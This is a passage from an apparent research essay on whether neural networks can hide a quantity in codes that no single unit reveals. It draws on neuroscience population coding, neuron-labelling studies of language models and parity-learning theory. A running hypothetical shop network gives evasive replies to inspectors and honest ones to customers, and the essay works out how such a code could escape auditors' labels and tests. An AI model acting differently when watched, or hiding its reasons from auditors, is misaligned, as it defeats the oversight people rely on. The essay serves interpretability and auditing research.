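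There can be very little of that information, though. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives a simple circuit for parity. Gate 1 fires if at least one input is on, gate 2 if at least two are, and so on, and the circuit adds the gates' outputs with alternating signs. The sum is 1 if the number of active inputs is odd and 0 if it is even. With three fair bits, the middle gate carries 0.19 bits of information about the parity. With 101 fair bits, every gate carries less than 0.005 bits. If the sum fed directly into a token's score, no single neuron would hold the answer.

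A network can also avoid leaking anything. Suppose the Belgian network chooses between three stock replies, one honest and two evasive. It gives the first evasive reply a score of A − B, the second a score of B − A, and the honest one a constant ½. On a French email to Flanders the scores are 1, −1 and ½, so the first evasive reply wins. On a Dutch email to Wallonia the second one wins. When language and region agree, both evasive replies score 0 and the honest one wins. The network acts on every mismatch, yet its only neurons are "French" and "address in Wallonia", and neither carries any information about *H*. A program combines the two when it picks the highest score. This constructed example refutes the claim that some neuron must reveal *H*, though nothing suggests that trained networks work this way.

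A weaker claim still holds. If *H* changes the network's behaviour, that behaviour carries information about *H*, and anyone can read the replies. Even this assumes that the network recombines the shares internally or at its output. It could instead make one harmless choice of wording depend on one share and another choice depend on the other, and an outside accomplice could combine them.

The reason for the shop's evasive replies can be hidden, even though the replies themselves can't. A unit that promotes the phrase "we are looking into your request" might be correctly labeled as doing that, but the label wouldn't show which customers get the phrase or why. An auditor who notices the evasive replies can trace back from them to look for the cause. But if the auditor's sample contains no emails that trigger them, or if the replies look like ordinary caution, the auditor will see no reason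 in the output to investigate.

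## How do groups of brain cells carry what no single cell shows?

Neuroscientists have analyzed the activity of groups of brain cells together since the 1980s. In several experiments, a group carried information that most of its cells, tested one at a time, did not seem to carry. Most of these results come from many faint signals added together, though they can look like secret sharing. An auditor could find such signals more easily than parity.

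### Cells that prefer a direction

*Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes how Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded cells in a monkey's motor cortex, which controls movement. The monkey held a handle at a light in the centre of a table, then moved it to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on. About 75% of the cells active during these movements had a preferred direction. Each of these cells fired most for its preferred direction and gradually less for directions further from it.

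*Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual formula for a cell's firing rate when the arm moves at angle θ:

*f*(θ) = *b* + *k* cos(θ − θ₀)

Here *b* is the cell's average rate, θ₀ is its preferred direction and *k* is how far the rate rises above *b* in that direction. A cell with *b* = 20 spikes per second, *k* = 10 and a preferred direction of 90° fires 25 times per second whether the arm moves at 30° or 150°, so its rate alone doesn't determine the direction.

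Four such cells, preferring 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, can together indicate the direction of a movement. For a movement at 30°, their firing rates differ from the average by 8.7, 5, −8.7 and −5. Each difference can be drawn as an arrow of that length along the cell's preferred direction, reversed if the number is negative. The sum of these arrows, called the population vector, is 17.3 along 0° and 10 along 90°, so it points to 30°.

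Anyone who labelled these cells would mention direction, so nothing here is hidden. But the result depends on how you combine their responses. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, the population vector did better than chance at identifying which way a pattern was moving, but much worse than more complex decoders (the neuroscientist's equivalent of probes). Most of those neurons respond to two opposite directions, so their arrows largely cancel.

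### Adding up weak signals

A group can also be informative when each member is barely informative. Suppose a unit's activation is slightly higher on average when the hidden quantity *H* is 1 than when it is 0. The separation *d*′ is the difference between the two averages divided by the activation's standard deviation when *H* is fixed. If the activation follows a bell curve for each value of *H*, and both values are equally common, the best way to guess *H* is to check whether the activation is above the midpoint between the averages. This guess is right with probability Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below *x*. For *d*′ = 0.1, that is Φ(0.05), or 52%.

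When *N* such units with independent variation are added up, the difference between the averages grows *N* times, but the standard deviation grows only √*N* times, because the units' fluctuations partly cancel. The separation therefore grows by a factor of √*N*. With 1,000 units, the separation is 0.1 × 31.6 = 3.16, and the reader is right 94% of the time.

With 100 trials for each value of *H*, a standard test at the 5% significance level would miss a unit this weak about nine times in ten, so an experimenter would label roughly 890 of the 1,000 units "non-selective". Yet a decoder that used only those 890 units, weighting each by the small difference measured in the same 200 trials, would be right on nearly 80% of new trials.

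### When units share their noise

Real neurons don't vary independently. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of correlation between them. Neurons have a signal correlation when their average responses to different stimuli are similar, and a noise correlation when they tend to fire above or below their averages together across repeats of the same stimulus.

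If all *N* units fire more when *H* is 1, and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ, the separation becomes

*d*′ × √( *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) )

A correlation of only 0.01 between the noise in different units reduces the accuracy of 1,000 units from 94% to 68%. Even an unlimited number of units would reach 69%, because adding units doesn't remove the noise they share.

Shared noise can also help. Suppose half of the units fire more when *H* is 1 and the other half fire less. The reader can subtract one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise and keeps the signal. With a correlation of 0.5, accuracy rises to 99%. Panzeri and colleagues point out that the pattern of correlations matters more than their strength. The damaging correlations are those that make the population respond as it would to a slightly different stimulus. Practice seems to reduce the problem. According to *Plasticity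 of Persistent Activity and Its Constraints*, noise correlations fall after animals train on a task, which makes more information available to a decoder.

A neuron with no signal of its own can still improve a reader's accuracy. Suppose neuron X has a separation of 0.1, neuron Y is unrelated to *H*, and the noise correlation between them is 0.99. Subtracting nearly all of Y's activity from X's removes most of the noise and raises accuracy from 52% to 64%. This is synergy, because Y helps only in combination with X. Y would look innocent in any single-unit test, although X would still reveal a little about *H*.

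### Shuffling the trials

Researchers can find out whether correlations matter by shuffling. They take all the trials with the same value of *H* and, for each neuron separately, rearrange its responses among them. Each neuron keeps exactly the same set of responses to each value, but the combinations that occurred on single trials disappear. The researchers then train and test the decoder again. For the best possible decoder, the examples so far and the two-share code give:

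| Code | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 weak units, independent noise | 94% | 94% |
| 1,000 weak units with the same preference, correlation 0.01 | 68% | 94% |
| 1,000 weak units, half with each preference, correlation 0.5 | 99% | 94% |
| Two shares of a secret bit | 100% | 50% |

Shuffling completely destroys the two-share code. Normally the shares always match when the secret is 0, but after shuffling they match only half the time, whether the secret is 0 or 1.

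The result of shuffling depends on which trials the researchers mix. In the Belgian shop's network, the units "French" and "address in Wallonia" together determine whether language and region disagree. Shuffling among all mismatched emails, and among all matched ones, breaks this code, but shuffling only among emails with the same language and region changes nothing, because each unit has the same activation on all of them. A study that shuffles repeats of a single stimulus could therefore miss a code that depends on how several stimulus properties combine.

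Whether the secret can be recovered also depends on the type of decoder. A linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, can be right on at most three of the four combinations of two shares. A decoder that compares the average activity for each value of the secret does no better than chance, because those averages are identical.

### Decoding from neurons that failed a test

In *Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2021) recorded neurons in five epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus, two regions deep in the brain. The patients looked at 500 photographs of celebrities while a camera tracked their eyes. Of 365 neurons, 74 fired at significantly different rates when the patient looked at the eyes rather than the mouth. The combined activity of the other 291 still distinguished looking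 at the eyes from looking at the mouth, mainly later in each fixation.

This result is very unlikely to be synergy. The decoder averaged the responses to each facial feature into a template and matched new fixations against the two templates. If each neuron's true average response had been the same for both features, the templates would have been identical. Cao and colleagues also pooled neurons from different recording sessions, and neurons from different sessions can't share trial-to-trial noise. The 291 neurons had failed a test of their firing over the whole fixation, so some could have responded differently to the two features, but too weakly or too briefly to pass.

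Much the same is true of *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* (Lee, James and colleagues, 2026). Lee and colleagues trained 17 mice to sort moving patterns of 500 dots into two categories. In the harder trials, each dot moved in its own randomly chosen direction, and the mouse had to judge the average direction, although no dot moved exactly that way. About a third of the neurons in the primary visual cortex were selective for the average direction, and fewer in the parietal cortex. In both areas, the less selective half of the neurons still represented the average direction as a group. Lee and colleagues measured this by averaging the responses of neurons with the same preferred direction, which adds up weak signals but would not detect parity. They call their findings correlational because they didn't interfere with the neurons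 to test whether the mice used these signals.

Chiang, Wallis and Rich (2022), in *Cognitive strategies shift information from single neurons to populations in prefrontal cortex*, observed information becoming more spread out across neurons. Two monkeys had to look at each of six identical targets exactly once. In some blocks of trials they settled into a fixed order, which reduced their errors. In those blocks, single neurons were less tuned to the targets' locations, but a decoder reading about 40 neurons at once identified the locations just as well and the position in the sequence better.

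Chiang and colleagues removed one neuron at a time from the decoder to find out why. When the monkeys followed a routine, each removal made less difference, and the decoder needed more neurons to reach its best accuracy. Noise correlations didn't change consistently, so the likely explanation is again weak signals, this time spread over more cells. Each neuron's part in the code was also unstable, with only 16 of 1,077 neurons informative in the same way in every block.

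But information is not always spread across the whole group. In Chiang and colleagues' data, the sequence could be decoded about as well from the more useful part of each group as from the whole group. Panzeri and colleagues describe a similar result, in which a small subset of neurons carried essentially all the information in the recorded population. Averaging over random subsets had hidden this by making information seem to grow steadily with the number of neurons.

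### Evidence for true synergy

Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues studied shared noise directly in *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (2017). They recorded many prefrontal neurons at once while monkeys remembered a location. Neurons with similar preferences were more strongly coupled, and those with different preferences inhibited each other more. The researchers used a linear decoder to measure how this structure affected the remembered information. According to Chiang and colleagues' summary, the best groups often relied on poorly tuned neurons, as one would expect if some of them helped cancel noise, as neuron Y does. Leavitt and colleagues use "complex synergy" to mean an interaction between the properties of single cells and those of the group, not a measured number of bits.

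*Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles* (Backen, Treue and Martinez-Trujillo, 2018) used the shuffling control on neurons from two monkeys attending to one of two moving patterns. The researchers built groups either by adding the best single neurons in order or by adding whichever neuron most improved the group. In one monkey, shuffling significantly changed how well the groups built by the second method decoded the attended location, but not those built by the first method. This suggests that the second method had found useful correlations. But a search over many groups also finds some that decode well by chance. When Chiang and colleagues ran the same kind of search on scrambled data, accuracy was slightly above chance.

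The experiment closest to secret sharing is by Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed prefrontal neurons in monkeys that were remembering sequences of objects. Many had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of task variables. After removing each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task from the data, Rigotti and colleagues could still decode that aspect from the population.

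Two neurons can together carry information that neither carries alone. Suppose an animal sees red squares, blue squares, red triangles and blue triangles equally often. One neuron fires for anything red, and another fires for red squares and blue triangles. Each neuron fires for half of the squares and half of the triangles, so neither alone carries any information about shape. But the object is a square when both neurons fire or neither does, and a triangle when only one fires.

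This is true synergy, but the experimenters produced the zero by altering the recordings. An accurate label for the second neuron would also mention squares and triangles, so a reader would know that shape was involved, even though a statistical test of that neuron against shape would show no relationship.

Neurons that mix properties are useful to a brain for reasons unrelated to concealment. Miller and Fusi (2013) explain that a cell that only adds up the outputs of specialised neurons can't respond to two matching pairs of pictures and ignore the mismatched pairs, which is the XOR problem. Adding one neuron that responds to a combination solves it, as in the Belgian shop's network. Mixing also protects against noise. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared neurons for single properties ("red", "square") with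 neurons for combinations ("red square"). With two properties and the same energy, the combination code doubles the squared distance between the responses that are easiest to confuse. It's unclear how common such neurons are, since *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas.

*Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory* describes another possible example. While monkeys remembered a cue, the firing rates of their prefrontal neurons sometimes stopped carrying any information about it. During these lapses, the pattern of which neurons tended to fire together still carried that information. The researchers suggest that temporarily strengthened synapses preserve the memory until it reappears in the firing rates.

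### From brains to artificial networks

The pooling calculation applies to any set of numbers, but "noise" means something different in an artificial network. A forward pass has no randomness of its own, so the variation comes from the rest of the input. In the shop's network, the activity of two units can rise and fall together across emails from inspectors because the emails vary in length. This is shared noise for anyone trying to detect inspectors from those units. An auditor can remove much of it by changing the sender and keeping the rest of the email fixed, but a neuroscientist can't make a monkey's brain repeat a trial exactly.

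Weak signals are also much easier to detect in a network than in a brain. About 2,100 inputs for each value of *H* are enough to detect a unit with a separation of 0.1 nine times in ten, and an auditor can run millions. Many units with signals as weak as those of "non-selective" brain cells would count as selective in a network, if the auditor knew which quantity to test for.

Synergy is harder to measure in either case. *MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), a software toolbox for analysing neural recordings, recommends estimating information directly from joint responses only for groups of two or three neurons, because larger groups have too many possible combinations for the available trials. Nine on-off neurons have 512 joint patterns, but each of Lee and colleagues' sessions had only 320 trials. An auditor has far more data, but the number of patterns still doubles with each added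 unit.

Neuroscientists also record only a tiny part of the brain. If three neurons encode a bit by parity and the electrodes reach only two of them, the recording contains no information about the bit. So the fact that these experiments have found few parity-like codes is only weak evidence that brains don't use them. An auditor of an artificial network can record every unit, so no part of the code is missing, and can alter any group of units to see whether the network's behaviour depends on them. But the auditor still has to work out which units to analyse together.

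## How well can single units be labelled, and what do the labels leave out?

In 2023, researchers mostly failed to label the neurons of language models. Cammarata recalls that Anthropic researchers scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point rubric that year, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them far easier to label, at least when they fire strongly.

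### What counts as one job

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons in the shop's network. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* (the gate) and *u*, and its activation is SiLU(*g*) × *u*. SiLU(*g*) is roughly *g* when *g* is well above zero, and stays between −0.28 and 0 when *g* is negative. A strong activation therefore usually requires a positive gate, and its sign depends on *u*.

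Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and counts them separately. This makes sense because the two poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) separates all four sign combinations of *g* and *u*, because in some neurons they have quite different functions.

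Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A job can be fairly broad. One neuron began as a detector for the letters "iy", later also responded to "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job spreading to neighbouring cases, but a stricter judge might count two. The count also depends on how weak an activation the judge includes. One neuron, for example, fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

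Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise. The rise from 1.7% also doesn't measure progress on one fixed test, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers read. To interpret these vectors, they used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that shows which concepts a model is poised to put into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. An auditor can therefore label what a neuron outputs as well as when it fires.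 However, the 1% figure applies to single occasions, so a neuron could still have unrelated uses in different texts.

### How well labels predict what neurons do

Tigges and colleagues tested how much of a network's performance depends on the strong activations that labels describe. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router picks a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. The chosen experts in a layer contain 4,096 neurons in total. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of these (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

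They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. The descriptions were 95% accurate on a lenient test, in which a judge model only had to distinguish random text from passages on which the neuron fires. Random text rarely mentions ships, so the label "ships" would do nearly as well as "the Titanic" for the Titanic neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on the examples that activate a unit most strongly, plus random ones, fail their checks for this kind of error.

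In a harder test, the judge simulates the neuron by using the description to predict its activation on each token. The researchers ablate the neuron, measure the damage to the network's predictions, then substitute the simulated activations and measure again. When the neurons fired strongly, the substitution repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text, which would be hard to do with a wrong description.

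Simulating one neuron is much easier than simulating a whole layer. In EleutherAI's *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, researchers replaced all the activations in a sparse version of one layer with predictions from their labels. The loss rose about as much as if they had deleted the layer's output, and a sparse autoencoder gave similar results. Small errors add up across a layer. If a layer has 10,000 units and 50 of them should fire on a given token, labels that wrongly predict firing for 1% of the inactive units would add about 100 false activations.

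### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Good labels are of little use if an auditor can't work out which neurons matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They scored each set of neurons in two ways:

- **Faithfulness:** They replaced all activations outside the set with their averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. A perfect set scores 1.
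- **Completeness:** They replaced the activations inside the set instead and left the others alone. A perfect set scores 0, because nothing else in the network can do the job.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, a set about as compact as the best sets of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because researchers measured a layer's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations, they needed sets about 100 times smaller.

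Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced the answer to 257 neurons. They picked out 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful labels, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The account is convincing for those 23 neurons, but it leaves out the other 234. They accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

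Facts seem to be spread out in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is good for an auditor, because such a neuron gives a hint about the fact, whereas a share gives none.

For most text, nobody has found a compact group of neurons that explains the model's prediction. Shilov, Fel and colleagues used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that repeatedly matter together (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). On new prompts, a group explained the contribution of at least one layer 10.3% of the time, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The true figure could be higher, since the search covered only the last token of each prompt and put each neuron in one group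 at a time.

### Larger models and unfamiliar text

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needs 21.5%, or about 286,000. In the three other model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, the number rose between 1.4-fold and 6.1-fold from the smallest model to the largest.

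inneratom-ai also questions how far the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends on its design. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, a shared one that is always on. Counting that expert, their rule keeps about 18% of active neurons, although ranking all the neurons together brings the number needed down to 12%. The router may also flatter the neurons. If it sends an expert only tokens from computer code, a neuron in that expert can look like a specialist in code without being very selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

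All 286,000 neurons could still have excellent labels, but an auditor of a large model has to consider many more neurons at once.

The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explaining familiar text is a weak test of a theory, and that a theory is valuable when it predicts what happens in new situations. testingthewaters recommends tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on strings of random words, and on prompts written to break a model's rules. Testing only on ordinary text leaves a serious gap in the search for a hidden quantity, because a network might use one only in situations that such text doesn't contain.

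### What has no label

Labels most obviously leave out weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could tell one neuron's examples from another's. They compared neurons with the features of a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what a layer does. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the judge saw the strongest examples, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect from informal checks that weak activations could be just as interpretable, but they didn't test this.

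Some weak activations matter. When *g* and *u* are both negative, their product SiLU(*g*) × *u* is usually small and positive. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning in the pruned model with these "double-negative" activations. According to *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025), negative values also help a model tell grammatical patterns apart, and a label written from strong positive examples would miss that.

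A neuron may reliably detect something its label doesn't mention. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that could detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons they selected scored an average of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text on which each neuron fired most strongly almost never contained the phrase. An auditor who read only the labels would therefore have no reason to suspect a particular phrase, even though a probe for that phrase could find it.

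Neuron labels also leave out attention, which can combine shares without using a neuron. An attention head sets how much one position in a text draws on another by multiplying numbers from the first position by numbers from the second and adding up the products. If each position holds one share, written as +1 or −1, the product is +1 when the shares match and −1 when they differ, which is their XOR. The head could then copy different information depending on a secret that no neuron had revealed.

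Sparse autoencoders also leave part of the activations unlabelled, because the features they find don't add up exactly to the activations. The difference is called the reconstruction error. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that, even with the best sparse autoencoders of the time, replacing the activations at one layer with the reconstruction usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Arora and colleagues followed common practice and counted the error as part of the circuit when it was important enough, so a circuit made of features can include a part that nobody can read.

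Not all of the error affects behaviour. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's strongest neurons and trained a small correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the layer's output was less accurate. A transcoder's features are also partly arbitrary. They trained transcoders twice from different random starting points, and even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run. Two auditors with equally good tools could therefore end up with very different lists of features.

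### How much could a code carry there?

A layer's weaker neurons have plenty of room to store a secret. In the pruned model, 3,776 neurons per layer fall outside the strongest 320 on each token. If each of them could take two distinguishable weak values, a layer could store 3,776 bits per token. If the network split each hidden bit into three shares, one per neuron, the layer could store 1,258 hidden bits. The shop's network needs only one to record that an inspector is writing.

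Zeroing all of these neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%, which makes it harder for them to have a large effect. But the loss is an average, so a large effect on a few tokens may barely change it. Suppose the loss is 3 bits per token, so that a 2.9% rise is 0.087 bits, and the inspector flag matters at only one token in a 300-token reply, where it makes the network honest instead of evasive. Without the flag, the network treats everyone as a customer, and the honest token becomes 32 times less likely. This adds 5 bits to the loss once in each reply to an inspector, or 0.017 bits per token, which is well below the 0.087-bit rise.

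Losing the flag would account for about a fifth of the rise if every email came from an inspector, but only about one five-thousandth if one in 1,000 did. The auditor would do better to compare the full and pruned networks token by token, since a 32-fold change is easy to see in a single reply. But this works only if the test emails include one from an inspector.

The strongest neurons have less room to hide information but more influence on the output. If each of the 320 could fire slightly more or less strongly without contradicting its label, they could store 320 bits per layer. Simulation also failed to recover 27% of the restorable damage, which shows that details missing from the descriptions affect the output. Most of that shortfall probably comes from imprecise descriptions, since a short phrase can't specify an exact activation on every token. Still, an auditor can't assume the unexplained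 part of a strong activation is harmless noise.

These figures are rough upper limits on what would fit, and they are not evidence that any network uses the space for a code. They do rule out the argument that too little of the network remains unexplained to hide a secret.

### Complete labels would still leave out the combinations

A label is accurate if it is true of the unit, and complete if it covers everything the unit does. "Titanic" is an accurate label for Cammarata's neuron but not a complete one, because it leaves out the steam engines. Better labelling can add what is missing, but even complete labels for every unit would not describe what later parts of the network do with several units together.

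In the Belgian shop's network, the units "French" and "address in Wallonia" would pass every test described so far. Each has one function, and a simulator with an exact label could restore all the performance lost by ablating either. The secret is whether the two units disagree, which a label for a single unit can't express. Labels that describe a unit's effect on outputs would help in some cases. In the version with three stock replies, the "French" unit raises the score of one evasive reply and lowers the score of the other. An auditor who saw this would at least know that language affects which customers get an evasive answer.

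Real networks contain far more benign combinations of units that are still hard to see one unit at a time. When Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate, they found no neuron dedicated to red in the layer they studied. Instead, three neurons were active, each with several meanings. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly.

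Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama that together make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers and then removed the six in every possible combination. To measure the effect they used KL divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions don't change at all:

| Neurons removed from the group | Change in predictions |
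|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The two most important together | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

An auditor who ablated these neurons one by one would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. It is almost the opposite of parity, where losing any one share destroys the message, and it is easier to detect because each neuron's activity is informative by itself. But an auditor with accurate labels for all six still wouldn't know that the behaviour survives the loss of any one of them. Not every group is like this. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the change from 0.05 to 7.37.

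Checking combinations soon takes a lot of computation. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons on each token, which form about 41 billion pairs, and no pair would reveal anything about a code of order 3. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to interpret diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

The main long-term goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was once to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of particular incidents.

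## Can gradient descent find a code in which each unit is uninformative?

Even if a network has room for a code, gradient descent has to find it through small steps that each lower the loss, and a code that no single unit reveals provides very little gradient signal at first. The standard test case is parity. A learner sees strings of *n* random bits, each labeled with the parity of the same *k* bits, and has to work out which *k* they are. The bits correspond to shares, the label to the hidden quantity, and the learner to the reader.

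### Learning a parity that someone else chose

If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of several bits is their product. If the label is *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and the learner guesses *x*₁*x*₂, multiplying the guess by the label leaves only *x*₃, because a bit times itself is always 1. Since *x*₃ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, it averages 0, so the guess has no correlation with the label. The same is true of every wrong guess, because the bits it shares with the label cancel and the product of the rest averages 0. For a five-bit parity, a guess with four correct bits therefore has the same zero correlation as a guess with none. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a learner can't use correlations to find out which of its bits are right until all of them are.

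Gradient descent depends on correlations between individual inputs and the label. If a network only adds up weighted inputs and its weights start at zero, the first gradient on each weight is proportional to the average product of the label and that weight's input. When the label is the parity of two or more bits, this average is zero for every input, so the weights stay at zero.

The examples contain enough information to identify the right group of five bits. There are about 8 × 10¹² such groups among 1,000 bits, so little more than 43 labels would be enough. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the group quickly from about 1,000 examples. But gradient descent works with averages over examples rather than solving equations between individual ones.

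Kearns's statistical-query model, from 1998, describes learners that can only ask for averages over the data and get each answer with an error of up to τ. The squares of a query's correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1. If τ is 0.01, only correlations above 0.01 are sure to show, so one query can test at most 10,000 groups. In general, *T* queries can be enough only if *T*/τ² is at least of the order of *n*^*k*, which is how the number of groups grows. For 1,000 units:

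| Units in the group | Possible groups | Queries needed if τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | at least 50 |
| 3 | 166 million | at least 17,000 |
| 4 | 41 billion | at least 4 million |
| 5 | 8 × 10¹² | at least 825 million |
| 10 | 3 × 10²³ | at least 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The same bound applies to gradient descent when its gradients are imprecise, because each weight's gradient is an average over a limited batch of examples. But the bound does not rule out a parity of five for a large network, because a model with eight billion weights gets eight billion averages at every training step, well above 825 million.

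Those averages help only if they test different groups, and many neurons respond in much the same way. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) measures how many truly different responses a layer offers, which it calls the layer's effective width. A code can be much harder to find than to compute. Once the right *k* bits are known, a number of neurons proportional to *k* can compute their parity, but to find those bits among *D*, a two-layer network needs an effective width of roughly *D*^(*k*−1) × τ². With 1,000 bits and an error τ of 0.01, that is about 100 for a parity of three bits and 100 million for a parity of five, leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on *k*.

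### How small networks find a parity anyway

Non-linear neurons do get a faint signal. Barak and colleagues consider a neuron that gives all *n* inputs equal weight and fires when their sum is positive. The gradient on an input's weight depends on the average of the label times that input, counting only examples on which the neuron fires. Multiplying the label by the input leaves a parity of *k* − 1 bits if the input belongs to the parity, because the input cancels, and a parity of *k* + 1 bits if it doesn't. For even *k*, whether the neuron fires is more strongly correlated with the smaller parity than with the larger one, so the inputs in the parity get larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap, because a function's correlations with parities are its Fourier coefficients.

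The difference between the gradients shrinks quickly as *k* grows. With 101 bits and *k* = 2, their formula gives gradients of 0.04 for the right inputs and 0.0004 for the others. With *k* = 4, these fall to 0.0004 and 0.00001. To make the difference four times as large as the sampling error, training would need about 5,000 examples for *k* = 2 and 50 million for *k* = 4.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network to compute the parity of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using many batch sizes and starting points. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16 examples. Accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, so the networks weren't finding the answer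 by random guessing. The relevant weights had been growing all along, but the loss didn't show this, so anyone who watched only the loss would have had no warning that a network was learning to read a code.

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of examples needed to learn a parity of *k* among *n* bits from about *n*^(*k*+1), the earlier guarantee, to about *n*^(*k*−1). For a parity of five among 1,000 bits, that means 10¹² examples instead of 10¹⁸, leaving out constants and logarithms. The training method moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction of its gradient and ignores gradients below a threshold, so a faint but consistent signal counts as much as a strong one. However, unlike a language model, the network has the order of the parity built in, because its neurons raise their input to the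 *k*th power.

For a parity of two, Kou and colleagues' estimate is only about 1,000 examples. The Belgian shop's mismatch between language and region is a parity of this kind, and its two shares already exist as the units "French" and "address in Wallonia". If acting on mismatches lowered the loss, gradient descent would probably find them easily.

### Why high orders remain hard

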